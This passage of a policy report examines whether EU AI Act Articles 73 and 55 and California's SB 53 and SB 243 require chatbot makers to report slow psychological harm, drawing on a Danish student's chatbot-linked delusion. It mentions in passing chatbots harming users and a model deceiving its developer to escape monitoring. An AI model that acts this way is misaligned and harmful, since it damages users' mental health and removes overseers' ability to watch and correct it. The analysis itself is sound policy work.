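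Rowe and colleagues argue that searches of social media can be faster because they can begin as soon as users post, whereas experts may take months or years to revise a list of risks. Most existing lists, for example, treat the privacy and security risks of AI agents as extensions of older risks. Reddit users complained more specifically that they couldn't tell what an agent had done or stop it in time.

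### What companies must report by law

Reiter (2026), in *AI in Healthcare*, argues that governments should require chatbot companies to report safety problems and make it easy for users to report them too. The EU and California have introduced some reporting duties, but most of them fit sudden accidents better than slow psychological harm.

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | What companies must report | Does slow psychological harm qualify? |
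|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Applies, but the rules on high-risk systems start in December 2027 | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems | Rarely, because general chatbots are not on the high-risk list |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Has applied since August 2025 | Serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models | Yes, if it leads to death or serious harm to health |
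| California SB 53 | Took effect in January 2026 | "Critical safety incidents" | No |
| California SB 243 | First reports due from July 2027 | Referrals of companion chatbot users to crisis services | Only indirectly |

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to a death; serious harm to a person's health, to property or to the environment; a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The European Commission says the reporting duty in Article 73 is meant to help detect risks early.

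Companies have little or nothing to report under *Article 73* of the EU AI Act until the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply. Article 73 has a start date of August 2, 2026, and FPF (2026), a privacy think tank, confirms that a package of amendments left the Act's general start date unchanged. But the amendments delayed the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The delayed rules include those that determine which systems count as high-risk, according to the amended text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026).

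Even after 2027, the reporting duty in Article 73 of the EU AI Act will probably not cover most chatbots. The Act's high-risk list covers uses such as recruitment, exam marking, credit scoring and border control, but not general conversation or companionship. A chatbot that counts as a medical device could be high-risk, but its maker would use Article 73 only to report breaches of fundamental rights, and would report injuries under the existing rules for medical devices.

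Article 55 is more promising. In draft guidance, the European Commission (2025) notes that this article separately requires companies to report serious incidents involving general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which include the most powerful ones. A voluntary code of practice for these companies explicitly includes serious harm to mental health among these incidents. It gives them 15 days to report such harm, or 10 days if someone has died.

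Even with a reporting deadline, the company has to learn of the harm and accept that its model may have contributed. In the Danish student's case, even his doctors did not understand the chatbot's role for about six months, so a deadline for OpenAI would not have helped. The duty to report also starts late when a harm develops slowly. A user who gradually loses friends or stops making decisions alone may never suffer what the law would call serious harm to health. If that user ends up in hospital, a report might help protect others, but it would come too late to warn the user. Outside researchers may never see the report because of the Act's confidentiality rules.

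California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include injuries or deaths that result from the theft of a model or a loss of control over it, harm from a "catastrophic risk", and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack or help with making a biological weapon. If a chatbot contributed to 100 separate suicides, they would not meet this threshold because they would not be a single incident.

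SB 243, which California's governor signed in October 2025, comes closer to the harms that clinicians and families described. It requires operators of companion chatbots to report each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service, and how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. The figures would show how often the software detected a possible crisis, but not whether the chatbot had contributed to it. They would also leave out people like the Danish student, who was delusional and elated but gave the chatbot no reason to suggest a suicide hotline.
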